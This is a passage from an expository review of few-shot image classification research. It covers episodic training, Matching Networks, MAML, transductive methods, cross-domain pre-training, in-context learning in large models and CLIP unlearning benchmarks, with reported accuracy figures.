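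Dhillon, Chaudhari and colleagues (2019) got similar results in *A Baseline for Few-Shot Image Classification*. They also trained an ordinary classifier, but built the new last layer by copying in the network's output for each support picture, scaled to a standard length. This takes no training on the new classes, and it scored 56.2% on miniImageNet with one example. Training the entire network further on the five labelled pictures raised the score only to 57.7%. Tian and colleagues later got 61.1% from the same design of network by keeping its trained weights fixed, so adjusting millions of weights to five pictures probably did more harm than good.

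Adding background classes helped much more than adjustment did. Dhillon and colleagues trained on 7,491 classes from the full ImageNet collection, each with over 1,000 photographs, and drew their tasks from 13,007 rarer classes. Copying one output per class then gave 87.2% on 5-way tasks and 40.6% on 160-way tasks, where guessing scores 0.6%. The comparison with 56.2% is loose because the new classes differ from those in miniImageNet, but Baxter's theory predicts a change in this direction.

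They also warned that "progress may be illusory" in a field where researchers celebrate gains of a point or two. Their margin of error of 0.68 points over 1,000 tasks implies a standard deviation of about 11 points between tasks. The average over many tasks is still precise, but for someone with a single task, the choice among the leading methods matters less than which five classes the task contains.

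### Episodes as discarded comparisons

These baselines replaced both the episodes and the classification method. *On Episodes, Prototypical Networks, and Few-shot Learning*, by Steinar Laenen and Luca Bertinetto, isolates the effect of the episodes by keeping the nearest-neighbour idea and changing only which pictures the program compares during training.

Take a 5-way 1-shot episode with 15 queries per class. It contains 80 labelled pictures, which make 80 × 79 / 2 = 3,160 pairs. Any of these pairs could teach the network something, because the program knows whether the two pictures show the same class. But an episode compares queries only with stored pictures, which gives 75 × 5 = 375 pairs, or 12% of the total. The alternative is an older method called neighbourhood component analysis, which uses them all. For each picture i in a batch, it maximises the share of similarity that goes to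 pictures of the same class:

pᵢ = Σ_{j≠i, yⱼ=yᵢ} exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−‖zᵢ − zₖ‖²)

Here zᵢ is the embedding of picture i and yᵢ is its label. The formula is nearly the same as the one in Matching Networks, but it uses squared distance instead of cosine similarity and doesn't divide the pictures into a support set and queries.

On miniImageNet with one example, Laenen and Bertinetto got 58.9% accuracy from Matching Networks with the episode settings that Snell and colleagues had used, 60.8% with the best settings they could find, and 62.6% without episodes. The order was the same on two other collections of photographs. When they trained the non-episodic version on fewer pairs, discarding the rest at random, its accuracy fell as they discarded more. The episodic methods scored about as well as a non-episodic one that used the same number of pairs. This suggests that training in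 episodes has much the same effect as randomly discarding training data.

The best episode settings also broke the principle that training should copy the test, because they used five examples per class while the test used one. Chen and colleagues found something similar with prototypical networks, which did better on 5-way 1-shot tasks after practising on 30 classes at a time (47.7%) than on five (44.4%). Practising only on five classes can also hurt accuracy when the test has more classes. On 20-way tasks with five examples per class, their 18-layer Matching Networks scored 36.8%, the ordinary baseline 42.0% and its cosine version 50.9%.

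All these differences are small compared with the effect of a deeper network. Matching Networks scored 43.6% with four layers in Ravi and Larochelle's experiments and 58.9% with 12 layers in Laenen and Bertinetto's, a gain of 15 points, although Laenen and Bertinetto also changed the distance measure and the scaling of the embeddings. Training without episodes added another two to four points.

### MAML and the frozen network

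Matching Networks never change their weights for a new class, but another line of work tried to make the change itself fast. MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine proposed in 2017, searches for a set of starting weights from which a few steps of gradient descent on a support set give a good classifier. An inner loop takes those steps separately for each practice task, and an outer loop then moves the shared starting point so that the adjusted networks make fewer errors on the queries:

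θ′ = θ − α · ∇L_support(θ)

θ ← θ − η · ∇_θ L_query(θ′)

In this simplified version, θ is the starting point, θ′ is the weights after one inner step, L is the error, and α and η are the two learning rates.

MAML seemed to answer the complaint that gradient descent learns new classes too slowly. It was meant to let a network learn what a giraffe is by rearranging its weights after one picture. *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (Raghu, Raghu and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this happens. Oriol Vinyals, first author of the Matching Networks paper, was on the team.

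*Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* trained a five-layer network with MAML on miniImageNet, then blocked the inner loop from changing some of the layers at test time. The last layer has to change, since its first output may stand for dogs in one task and airplanes in the next. Freezing the other four layers lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 46.3% with one example, and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five. The similarity between a layer's responses before and after the inner loop, where 1 means identical, was above 0.9 for the first four layers and below 0.5 for the last. The network was reusing features it already had, even a third of the way through training.

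Raghu and colleagues then left the early layers out of the inner loop during training as well, and the 1-shot score was 46.7%, about the same as before. Finally, they removed the last layer at test time and classified each query by its cosine similarity to the stored pictures, as in Matching Networks. The method had been designed for fast learning, but this nearest-neighbour version with fixed embeddings scored 48.0%, with no loss of accuracy.

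This result covers new classes from the same collection of images as the background set, where the old features suit the new task. *Meta-ticket* (2022) cites evidence that reusing features works less well on other collections. BOIL, a variant of MAML that changes the early layers and leaves the last one alone, beats both MAML and the simplified version when the test images come from a different collection than the training images. A network may therefore gain from changing its features for an unfamiliar kind of picture, though one example provides little evidence for how to change them.

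### Solving the tasks without the labels

If most of the accuracy comes from the embedding, the labels in the support set may matter less than the phrase "learning from one label" suggests. Huang, Larochelle and Lacoste-Julien (2019), in *Are Few-Shot Learning Benchmarks too Simple?*, measured this by hiding those labels. They trained a prototypical network on labelled background classes as usual. At test time, in a 5-way 5-shot task, the program received 25 unlabelled pictures, with no information about their classes except that there were five, with five pictures each.

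The program embeds the 25 pictures, sorts them into five equal-sized groups of neighbours, and puts each query in the group with the nearest centre. Since the groups have no names, the scoring procedure gives each one the class name that best fits its members. The table compares the results with those of the same kind of network when it has the labels.

| Test, five examples per class | With support labels | Without support labels |
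|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 5-way | 99.7% | 99.1% |
| Omniglot, 20-way | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| miniImageNet, 5-way | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| General objects → birds, 5-way | 61.4% | 44.6% |

This is possible because all the tasks in a dataset sort pictures by the same rule. Omniglot tasks sort drawings by character, and miniImageNet tasks sort photographs by the kind of object they show. The network learned the rule from the background classes, so it can group new pictures without labels. Huang and colleagues contrast this with a task in which drawings could be sorted by shape, colour or border style. There a learner needs labels to find out which rule to use.

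They call only Omniglot solved without labels. Hiding the labels lowered accuracy by almost 11 points on miniImageNet, and by 17 points when the program was trained on general objects and tested on birds, so labels matter more when the new pictures are less familiar. The program's accuracy also depended heavily on knowing the group sizes. With ordinary clustering, which lets groups have any size, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 85.2% on 5-way Omniglot, and from 54.8% to 39.4% on miniImageNet with a small network. Part of that fall may have come from ordinary clustering getting stuck on a poor solution.

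Huang and colleagues didn't test tasks with one example per class, where their method would be meaningless. Five pictures of five different classes are already in five groups, so a learner without the labels could sort the queries equally well and would lack only the class names. In a 1-shot task, the program gets a class's position in the embedding from the picture, and the label only adds the class's name.

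The toddler with the picture book may be in much the same position if giraffes already look alike to the child. But a child also has to work out how broadly a new word applies, as with the Dalmatian called "blicket". An N-way task removes that problem, because its classes are all of the same general kind and the program only has to choose among them.

### Classifying all the queries together

Knowing the group sizes also raised the scores of a large family of later methods, called *transductive* methods. These use all the queries in a task to classify each one, so the unlabelled pictures can help them find the boundaries between classes, whereas an *inductive* method classifies each query on its own. Polis and Ilin's joint matching of 20 Omniglot characters is an extreme example of a transductive method.

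Dhillon and colleagues used a mild form. As they adjusted their network to the support set, they also pushed it to give confident answers on the queries, by adding a penalty for uncertainty:

loss = average of −log p(y | x) over the support set + average of H(p(· | q)) over the queries

The penalty is the entropy H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ of the probabilities that the network gives a query. For five classes with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 it is 1.42, and it falls to 0.46 when one class has probability 0.9 and the other four have 0.025 each. Training lowers the penalty by moving the network's class boundaries into the gaps between clusters of queries. Adding the penalty raised the 1-shot score on miniImageNet from 57.7% to 65.7% without extra labels.

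The method takes 20.8 seconds per task, compared with 0.07 for a prototypical network. A more basic problem with such gains is that standard tasks have exactly 15 queries of every class. A method can exploit this regularity, on purpose or by accident, but nobody sorting real photographs would know the class counts in advance.

Suppose the 75 queries are 35 giraffes, 20 okapis, 10 camels, 5 moose and 5 tapirs. A method that assigns exactly 15 queries to each class can get at most 15 + 15 + 10 + 5 + 5 = 50 of them right, or 67%, even with a perfect embedding. When the classes are equal in size, the same constraint corrects errors, because if more than 15 queries look like giraffes, some of them must be other animals.

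Veilleux, Boudiaf and colleagues (2022), in *Realistic Evaluation of Transductive Few-Shot Learning*, tested the effect of unequal class sizes. They kept 75 queries per task but drew the share of each class at random, so each class had 15 queries on average, with a standard deviation of about nine. PT-MAP, then the highest-scoring method on several benchmarks, assumes equal class sizes, and its 1-shot score on miniImageNet fell from 76.9% to 60.1%. SimpleShot, an inductive method that compares embeddings from an ordinary classifier with the average of each class, scored 63.0% in both settings.

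Other methods lost less. One that uses an entropy penalty fell from 63.6% to 58.5%, also below SimpleShot. Several others stayed ahead of SimpleShot, including one that fell from 71.8% to 67.3%. Unlabelled queries seem to add around four points on this test when the class sizes are unknown, far less than the 14 points that PT-MAP appeared to gain.

Even MAML's accuracy fell, from 51.4% to 47.6%. Its standard version adjusts the signals inside the network using averages over all of a task's queries, so some of its accuracy had come from the queries as well as the support set.

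### The case for episodes

Snell and colleagues argued that a network should train on the kind of task it will be tested on, and the 1-shot results still give that argument some support. The clearest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues' experiments on birds, where Matching Networks still beat both versions of the baseline when the networks were deeper. Every episode there consisted of similar classes, and Vinyals and colleagues had expected that kind of training to help with dogs. Laenen and Bertinetto's comparison didn't include the birds, so it doesn't show whether a non-episodic method that uses every pair would have closed this gap too.

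Raghu and colleagues also found an advantage for training on tasks, even though they showed that MAML barely adapts at test time. In their nearest-neighbour test on miniImageNet with one example per class, frozen features from MAML scored 48.4%, those from an ordinary classifier 39.7%, and those from an untrained network 32.9%. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an ordinary classifier's score depends on how carefully it is trained. Tian and colleagues got 55.3% from one of similar depth, though with more filters in each layer.

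A more principled defence of episodes is that they suit tasks whose classes conflict. Tian and colleagues could merge all their training tasks into one 64-way problem only because a picture of a wolf belongs to the wolf class in every task. If one task sorted pictures by shape and the next by colour, the same picture would need different answers, and no single classifier could learn both. A learner would have to work out the rule from the support set, and episodes are a natural way to practise that. Tian and colleagues say that their results don't count against meta-learning in general, and that methods such as MAML may still be preferable in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error.

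Episodes can also be used to finish training a network that was first trained as an ordinary classifier, as Vinyals and colleagues did with Inception in 2016. The prototypical network that scored 80.5% with the labels in Huang and colleagues' comparison was trained in this order. Laenen and Bertinetto got between 75.4% and 77.8% from prototypical networks trained on episodes alone, though the two laboratories' networks weren't identical.

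Ordinary training has since become a normal starting point for few-shot learning research. Veilleux and colleagues used it for all the non-episodic methods they compared because, they said, it had repeatedly outperformed most episodic approaches. They noted, though, that episodic methods still dominated the literature.

Research has also shifted from how a network is trained to which pictures it is trained on, and what happens when the new pictures are of a different kind. *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again* (2023) builds on several studies of transferring a network to new kinds of pictures, and on a 2022 paper by Hu, Li and colleagues subtitled "External data and fine-tuning make a difference". External data means pictures from outside the benchmark, whereas the earlier controls deliberately kept the training pictures fixed.

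## Experiments that remove or change the prior training

To find out how much a network's background pictures contribute, researchers have to remove them or replace them with pictures of something else, then test the network on the same few-shot tasks.

In *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?*, Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego (2026) both removed and changed the prior training. They tested Matching Networks, prototypical networks and relation networks on eight image collections. Relation networks learn how to score the similarity of two embeddings instead of using a fixed formula. Five of the collections contain symbols: Omniglot's characters, handwritten Greek, Egyptian hieroglyphs, historical Korean documents and music notation. The others are medical scans of organs and two sets of everyday photographs, miniImageNet and CIFAR-FS (tiny photographs in 100 classes).

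Each method had to learn new classes from each collection after one of these kinds of preparation:

- With no pre-training, the network starts with random weights and learns only from the support set.
- With in-domain pre-training, it first trains on other classes from the same collection, as in the usual benchmarks.
- With out-of-domain pre-training, it first trains on one of the other seven collections.

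Pre-training on the same kind of image as the test (in-domain) raised accuracy by an average of 33.41 points over no pre-training. Pre-training on a different collection of images (out-of-domain) raised it by 23.75 points, about 70% as much. These averages combine tasks with one, five and ten examples per class, so they don't measure one-shot learning alone.

### New classes, familiar pictures

A benchmark uses different classes for training and testing so that a network can't learn the test classes beforehand, but the test pictures can still closely resemble the training pictures. Every Omniglot character is a set of thin dark strokes on a white background, so much of what a network learns from a thousand characters also applies to the next one. miniImageNet also contains similar classes, such as house finches and robins, or meerkats and ferrets.

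Galan-Cuenca and colleagues explain the effect with a relation that they adapt from the theory of transferring models between kinds of data:

R_new ≲ R_old + ½ · d + λ

R_new is the error on the new tasks and R_old is the error on the training tasks. d measures how differently the network's embeddings of the two sets of pictures are distributed, and λ is the error that the best single classifier for both sets would still make. Using different classes for the training and new tasks doesn't change d, which stays small as long as the pictures come from the same source. The relation is only a guide here, because the original theorems don't cover tasks whose classes are all new.

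They call the extra accuracy an "optimistic bias", because people who need few-shot learning often lack labelled pictures from the same domain. A hospital with three scans of a rare disease may not have thousands of labelled scans of other diseases. This is a fair objection to using the benchmarks to predict performance in hospitals, but a weaker one to comparing the networks with children, who have usually learned about other animals before they see a giraffe.

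### Symbols and photographs

In-domain pre-training had a much larger advantage over out-of-domain pre-training on symbols than on photographs. On each of the five symbol collections, it added between 37 and 46 points and clearly beat out-of-domain pre-training. On CIFAR-FS it added 13.43 points, 2.98 more than out-of-domain pre-training did, and on miniImageNet it added 9.97 points, 2.02 more.

The choice of outside collection also mattered. On Omniglot's 5-way 1-shot tasks, networks scored 62.3% after pre-training on Omniglot itself, compared with an average of 43.4% after training on another collection and about 35% after training on the worst one. On 20-way tasks with five examples per class, pre-training on Omniglot gave 61.7%, and the seven outside collections gave between 45.5% and 72.6%. At least one outside collection therefore prepared the networks better than Omniglot did on these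 tasks, probably because Omniglot has only 20 drawings of each character, while the Greek and Korean collections have around a thousand examples per class.

Across all eight collections, choosing the best outside source instead of the worst added 11.2 points on average. Simply choosing a source of the same broad type as the target, such as another set of handwritten characters, typically came within 2.4 points of the best choice. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues also combined many measures of similarity into a score that came within 1.4 points, but they picked that score because it predicted the gains for these same collections, so it may do less well on others.

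Out-of-domain pre-training helped less on tasks with more classes. It added an average of 23.64 points on 5-way tasks and 10 points on 20-way tasks. On both sets of photographs, networks pre-trained on another collection did worse on 20-way tasks than networks trained only on the support set. The two averages don't cover the same collections, though, because the organ scans have 11 classes and the hieroglyphs have 18, too few for a 20-way task.

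### Training further on the one example

Galan-Cuenca and colleagues then let the pre-trained networks train further on the labelled pictures of each new task. With ten examples per class, this raised accuracy by 10.15 points after out-of-domain pre-training and by 3.19 points after in-domain pre-training. With one example per class, the further training raised accuracy by 3.80 points after out-of-domain pre-training but lowered it by 0.45 points after in-domain pre-training.

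One example helped so little partly because of how the networks were adapted. The program builds small practice tasks by drawing both the stored pictures and the queries from the support set. If that set has only one picture of a giraffe, the network practises matching the picture to itself, which can't teach it how two giraffes differ. Networks trained on the same kind of image had already learned roughly how such pictures vary, so this practice didn't help them. Networks trained on another domain could at least adjust to the general look of the new pictures.

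### Background pictures without labels

Galan-Cuenca and colleagues also removed the labels from the outside collections. In the more successful of their two methods, each unlabelled picture becomes its own class. The program crops, slightly rotates, blurs and recolours the picture to make altered copies, uses these as the support set, and trains the network to match the original to them.

One method of pre-training without labels raised accuracy by 27.71 points over no pre-training, compared with 27.97 points for the same procedure with labels. Both figures include further training on the support set; without it, the gains were 19.78 and 20.35 points. The other method sorted the unlabelled pictures into 1,000 groups by similarity and treated each group as a class, which added 24.98 points.

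Labels on the background pictures therefore barely helped here. This bears on the phrase "very little supervision" in the Matching Networks paper, because it suggests that the benefit of prior training comes mostly from the pictures. Networks trained on much messier images from child-worn cameras support the same idea. But Galan-Cuenca and colleagues removed the labels only from the outside collections, where labels are least likely to help. The names of hieroglyphs give a network little information about photographs, but labels on cows and horses might well help it recognise giraffes.

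### How far to trust the numbers

The networks in this study were weak. After in-domain pre-training, they scored 62.3% on 5-way 1-shot Omniglot tasks, compared with 98.1% in the 2016 paper. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues shrank every picture to 40 by 40 pixels to give all the collections the same format, and they warn that their scores may not be comparable with other results. Shrinking leaves a miniImageNet photograph with less than a quarter of its pixels. Image size can't explain the low Omniglot score, because Vinyals and colleagues used even smaller Omniglot images of 28 by 28 pixels. Short training is a more likely cause, since the networks were pre-trained on only 4,000 episodes.

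The averages are also not precise to the two decimal places reported. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues give the gain from labelled out-of-domain pre-training as both 23.75 and 20.35 points, apparently because they averaged the same experiments differently. Using the lower figure would widen the gap between out-of-domain and in-domain pre-training from about 10 points to about 13.

These weaknesses probably don't affect the ranking of the three kinds of preparation, because all three conditions shared them and the differences on symbols are very large. They may explain the small gap on photographs, though. Even in-domain pre-training added only 10 points on miniImageNet, so changing the preparation couldn't lower the score by much. In Chen and colleagues' tests on new birds, Matching Networks did over 30 points worse after training on general objects than after training on other birds. Both training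 sets consisted of colour photographs, so the domain can matter a great deal even among photographs.

### The same comparison with a deeper network

Ullah, Carrión-Ojeda and colleagues (2023) checked the ranking in *Meta-Album*. They gathered 30 image collections, ranging from birds, bacteria and cars to satellite images and computer-generated characters, with 40 pictures per class. They trained an 18-layer network on 60,000 tasks, using images of 128 by 128 pixels. In the cross-domain condition, the networks trained on collections other than the one used for testing, but these could include a similar type. For example, a network could train on fungi before being tested on flowers.

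The table gives the average accuracy over the 30 collections on 5-way 1-shot tasks, where guessing scores 20%.

| Method | Background pictures from the same collection | Background pictures from other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Matching Networks | 43% | 35% |
| Prototypical networks | 51% | 38% |
| Ordinary classifier with a new last layer | 45% | 40% |

Networks trained from scratch on the five labelled pictures averaged 31%. The ranking is therefore the same as in the 2026 study, but the gains are much smaller, partly because many of these collections are hard for every method. Ullah and colleagues describe the drop between the two columns as not dramatic. That is fair for the averages, but the drop removed about two-thirds of Matching Networks' advantage over training from scratch.

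Accuracy again fell most on characters. On the three character collections, prototypical networks scored between 89% and 92% after training on the same collection, and between 20% and 29% after training on others. Without those collections, the average drop for prototypical networks is about 7 points rather than 13. Accuracy also fell sharply on some photographs, from 64% to 27% on car models and from 68% to 40% on birds.

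On one collection of satellite images, by contrast, Matching Networks scored higher after training on different collections (59%) than after training on the same collection's other classes (50%). That collection has only 1,800 pictures, so a larger and more varied background set apparently made up for being less relevant. The best outside source for Omniglot probably had the same advantage.

*NeurIPS'22 Cross-Domain MetaDL competition* (2022) reports that, in a contest built on these collections, networks also did significantly better when they started from weights trained on ImageNet instead of random ones. The organisers suggest that their background set may have been too small, or the training too short.

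### Road signs, satellites and X-rays

In *Meta-Dataset*, Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues (2019) had already objected that Omniglot and miniImageNet test a network only on more pictures from the collection it trained on. They combined ten collections and kept two, traffic signs and a set of everyday scenes, out of training. They also used ImageNet's own class hierarchy to divide it into 712 classes for training, 158 kinds of carnivore for tuning and 130 kinds of device for testing. This prevents the overlap between related training and test classes that made miniImageNet easier.

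Their tasks are also less regular than the standard ones. A task can have between five and 50 classes, with different numbers of examples for each, and every Omniglot task uses characters from a single alphabet. According to *Cross-domain Few-shot Learning with Task-specific Adapters* (2021), later researchers expanded the benchmark to 13 collections, five of which are held out of training even when a network may train on the other eight.

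These collections still consist mostly of ordinary photographs and drawings. *A Broader Study of Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (Guo, Codella and colleagues, 2019) trained 10-layer networks on miniImageNet and tested them on four kinds of image, each less similar to miniImageNet than the last. Pictures of diseased crops are ordinary but specialised photographs. Satellite images lack perspective, images of skin lesions also lack a natural scene, and chest X-rays lack colour as well.

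Guo and colleagues used at least five examples per class, so the table adds one-example results from a second paper. *Training-Free Spectral Transductive Refinement for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Classification* (Rahman, Rohan and colleagues, 2026) lists the scores of seven recent methods that classify each query separately. All of these networks were also trained on miniImageNet, and all the tasks are 5-way.

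| Images | Untrained network, 5 examples | Matching Networks, 5 examples | Fine-tuned classifier, 5 examples | Best of seven recent methods, 1 example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop diseases | 69.7% | 66.4% | 89.3% | 74.1% |
| Satellite images | 58.0% | 64.5% | 79.1% | 70.9% |
| Skin lesions | 37.9% | 36.7% | 48.1% | 38.1% |
| Chest X-rays | 21.8% | 22.4% | 26.0% | 23.1% |

The best recent methods are more accurate with one example than Matching Networks was with five, by six to eight points on crops and satellite images but by almost nothing on X-rays. Accuracy falls as the images become less similar to ordinary photographs, an ordering that Guo and colleagues had set in advance.

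Guo and colleagues also reported that Matching Networks did worse than a network with random weights, averaging 50.21% against 53.99% over all their tests. Almost all of that gap comes from the tasks with 50 examples per class, where the accuracy of Matching Networks on satellite images fell to 54%, from 77% with 20 examples. More examples shouldn't make a learner that much worse, so something probably went wrong when the method compared a query with 250 stored pictures. With five examples per class, Matching Networks and the random network were about level, so training in episodes on everyday photographs gave Matching Networks no overall advantage on these images. An ordinary classifier fine-tuned on the same five examples averaged about 13 points more.

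A better method may not fix the X-ray result, since fine-tuning with 50 examples per class reached only about 37% accuracy. The test is also narrow, because the X-ray collection has seven classes, which allow only 21 different groups of five, according to *Random Registers for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (2025). Guo and colleagues note that people also have trouble learning categories far from their experience, such as those in dermatology and radiology. An adult who sees one X-ray of a collapsed lung would probably not recognise the next one either, though none of these experiments tested people.

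Rahman and colleagues' method also uses the unlabelled queries. It links each picture in a task to the pictures most like it, predicts the queries' classes, and uses those predictions to refine its estimate of each class. With one example, it averaged 51.6% over eight kinds of image, compared with 48.1% for the best of the other methods. Its accuracy was only 24.8% on X-rays and 28.9% on skin lesions, the latter well below the 38.1% in the table. Rahman and colleagues think that the first predictions on skin lesions were so poor that the later steps reinforced the errors. The method also assumes that every query belongs to one of the five classes, and its tasks always have 15 queries per class, the regularity that Veilleux and colleagues criticised.

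A stronger network changed the result more than a stronger method did. Rahman and colleagues' 18-layer network, trained on the full ImageNet, scored 77.8% on 5-way 1-shot Omniglot tasks, and 83.3% after the refinement. It had trained on photographs, yet did much better on characters than Galan-Cuenca and colleagues' networks that had trained on Omniglot itself. The comparison slightly favours Rahman's network, because both of its scores use the unlabelled queries. Even so, a large amount of loosely related training seems able to replace a smaller amount of closely related training, at least for images as simple as drawn characters.

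### Learning from one picture, or from nothing

Training from scratch shows what a network can do with its built-in structure alone. In Ullah and colleagues' experiments, networks with no prior training scored about 31% on average with one example per class. After correction for guessing, that is like knowing the answer 14% of the time. The networks scored 20% or 21% on the three character collections, no better than guessing, but 57% and 60% on two texture collections and 58% on the leaves of medicinal plants. A network of this type applies the same small filters everywhere in a picture, which helps it pick up differences in colour and grain with little training but doesn't help it with the shape of a letter or an animal.

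More examples helped these networks surprisingly little. Accuracy on birds rose from 31% with one example per class to 45% with five, but only to 48% with 20. The training procedure was probably partly to blame, because other researchers have done better from scratch. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Deep Learning on Small Datasets without Pre-Training Using Cosine Loss*, trained networks on a few dozen photographs of each bird species or fewer. Accuracy was about 30% higher when they replaced the standard measure of error with one that depends only on the direction of the embedding. Their method makes small datasets more useful, but a few dozen photographs per species is still far more than one.

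In *A Critical Analysis of Self-Supervision, or What We Can Learn from a Single Image*, Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019) instead reduced the background set to one large, detailed picture. They cut it into many overlapping pieces, rotated, rescaled and recoloured the pieces, and trained a network on them without labels. The network's first few layers were as useful as those of a network trained on more than a million labelled ImageNet photographs. These layers respond to edges, colours and simple patterns, and one detailed picture apparently contains enough of those.

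The deeper layers did not match those from labelled training, and with the methods of 2019 they fell short even when Asano and colleagues used millions of unlabelled pictures. Deeper layers respond to larger and more specific things, such as the parts of an animal, and a single scene can't contain a wide variety of these. The experiment also doesn't show learning from one labelled example, because Asano and colleagues measured how useful each layer was by fitting a simple classifier to it with a large set of labelled photographs.

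## Large pre-trained models: one example after billions

Unlike a network that trains on a single picture, the large models of 2025 and 2026 learn from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, or from billions of pages and images, before anyone gives them a task. A user can then paste in a photograph of an unfamiliar animal, type its name, and ask which of five other photographs shows the same kind of animal. A correct answer may depend more on the earlier training than on the pasted photograph, so it would not necessarily show that the claim that deep learning systems need hundreds or thousands of examples of a class is out of date.

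### An example the model reads

The model processes the photograph as part of its input, along with the question, and its weights stay the same. Researchers call this in-context learning, as opposed to in-weights learning, in which gradient descent slowly adjusts the weights.

In-context learning became widely known in 2020 through GPT-3, a text-only OpenAI language model with 175 billion weights. OpenAI's researchers tested it with zero, one or a few worked examples in the input, which gave "one-shot" a second meaning. The single example often illustrated a task, such as translating a word from English into French, and GPT-3 had already learned a good deal of both languages. Such an example mainly shows the model which existing ability to use, rather than teaching it a new class.

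Models of this kind are transformers, networks built around an operation called attention. For each new piece of input, the network computes a list of numbers q, compares it with a list kᵢ for every earlier piece i, and adds up a third set of lists vᵢ, weighted by how well q and kᵢ match:

output = Σᵢ softmaxᵢ(q · kᵢ / √d) · vᵢ

Here d is the number of entries in q. If q is the embedding of the query, the kᵢ are the embeddings of the stored pictures and the vᵢ are their labels, this is almost the formula of Matching Networks, which use cosine similarity instead of the scaled dot product. The main difference is that Vinyals and colleagues built the matching of pictures to labels into their program, whereas a transformer repeats the operation over many layers and has to learn during training that copying the label of a similar earlier picture is useful.

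Whether it learns this depends on the training data, as Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) showed with Omniglot characters in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*. They labelled every character 0 or 1 and trained a small transformer on prompts with two labelled drawings and a query. One of the drawings always showed the same character as the query, so the network could either copy the label from the prompt or memorise each character's label in its weights.

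Ku and colleagues then varied how often the labels changed during training and how often the labels in the prompt were wrong. To see which strategy the network had learned, they gave it prompts whose labels contradicted the ones it had trained on. The network copied labels from the prompt when labels had changed often and prompts had been reliable, and relied on its weights when labels had stayed fixed and prompts had sometimes been wrong. With fixed labels, it could also start by copying and gradually switch to its weights during training.

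Training in episodes favours copying, because label three can mean pianos in one task and wolves in the next. But the word "giraffe" means the same thing on every web page, so a large model probably stores its meaning in its weights. The result comes from a four-layer network, much smaller than a commercial model, but it suggests why one model might use an example of an invented word and ignore an example of a familiar one.

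Like Matching Networks, the model also retains nothing about the new class once the photograph is no longer in its input.

### Did the model need the example?

A model that saw thousands of giraffes in training will recognise one without any example. If a benchmark gives it one labelled giraffe and reports 99% accuracy, the example may have contributed nothing. The useful measure is the gain:

gain = one-shot accuracy − zero-shot accuracy

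Zero-shot accuracy is a model's score when it is given the class names but no labelled example. Even if one labelled example raises this score, the gain doesn't show that the model can learn a concept unless the concept was new to it. On familiar classes, the zero-shot score may already be close to 100%, leaving little room for improvement.

Islam (2026), in *Gradient-Free Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision Models via Agentic Coding*, measured the gain for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but with five examples per class instead of one. The model had to name objects in cropped photographs, choosing from a list of classes. In a third condition, Islam gave it the same examples but replaced the class names with meaningless group labels.

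| Pictures | No examples | Five examples | Gain | Five examples, names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car models | 99.7% | 100.0% | 0.3 | 99.7% |
| Gulls and terns | 80.0% | 81.1% | 1.1 | 84.4% |
| Cat breeds | 94.7% | 98.3% | 3.6 | 98.6% |
| Aircraft variants | 93.3% | 96.1% | 2.8 | 97.2% |
| Ships seen from space | 40.8% | 46.7% | 5.9 | 40.6% |
| Cell lines under a microscope | 15.6% | 45.6% | 30.0 | 32.1% |

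On the first four sets, the examples added almost nothing because the model had already learned the classes in pre-training. On the cell lines, where its accuracy without examples was near chance, five examples per class tripled it. So a large model can learn from examples in its input, but the familiar collections used in most few-shot studies are poor tests of this ability. One example would probably have helped less than five.

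Islam concludes from the last column that the model can also solve these tasks by visual matching alone. That may be too generous, because a model that has already learned to tell sedans apart can use that knowledge to match two photographs of the same one, even when the names are hidden.

Unfamiliar pictures do not always produce a large gain. The model was poor at recognizing the ships, and five examples still added only about six points. Satellite images of ships contain few pixels that distinguish one type from another, so this result may be closer to those on X-rays, where no method did well.

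### Making a model forget the test classes

Another way to make a concept new to a model is to remove it from the model. Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025) did this in *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks* with CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned pictures. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing its embedding with the embeddings of phrases such as "A photo of a beagle", so it needs no labelled examples if it has already learned what a beagle looks like. Researchers have published many methods for improving CLIP with a few labelled pictures, but they tested them mostly on standard collections of subjects such as dogs, cars and birds, which CLIP had almost certainly been trained on.

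Nobody outside OpenAI can retrain CLIP without the dogs, since its training data are not public. Kravets and colleagues instead used "unlearning", which weakens the weights that a model uses for particular classes. For each weight, their program estimates how strongly the weight affects the classes to forget (F_f) and a sample of other classes to keep (F_r). If F_f is more than α times F_r, the program shrinks the weight θ:

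θ ← β · θ, where β = min(λ · F_r / F_f, 1)

If α is 5 and λ is 1, a weight that matters ten times as much for dogs as for everything else shrinks to a tenth of its size, while a weight that matters twice as much for dogs stays as it is. Kravets and colleagues removed seven collections this way, one at a time, and CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on the removed classes fell to a few percent at most.

They then ran 13 published few-shot methods and one of their own, SEPRES, on the altered CLIP, with one to 16 examples per class. The table shows SEPRES and three of the 13 published methods. Its first two columns are averages over the seven collections and all numbers of examples per class.

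| Method | Original CLIP | After unlearning | After unlearning, 1 example | After unlearning, 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 71.4% | 15.3% | 8.1% | 22.0% |
| PromptSRC | 74.7% | 20.1% | 11.2% | 29.2% |
| CLIP-LoRA | 74.9% | 19.2% | 7.9% | 30.4% |
| SEPRES | 75.4% | 56.4% | 32.7% | 76.9% |

The 13 published methods lost 55 percentage points of accuracy on average. CoOp, one of the best known, replaces the words "A photo of a" with lists of numbers that it tunes on the examples. It keeps the class name, which no longer helps CLIP recognise the class after the unlearning. Most of the apparent learning from a few examples therefore came from CLIP's existing knowledge of the classes.

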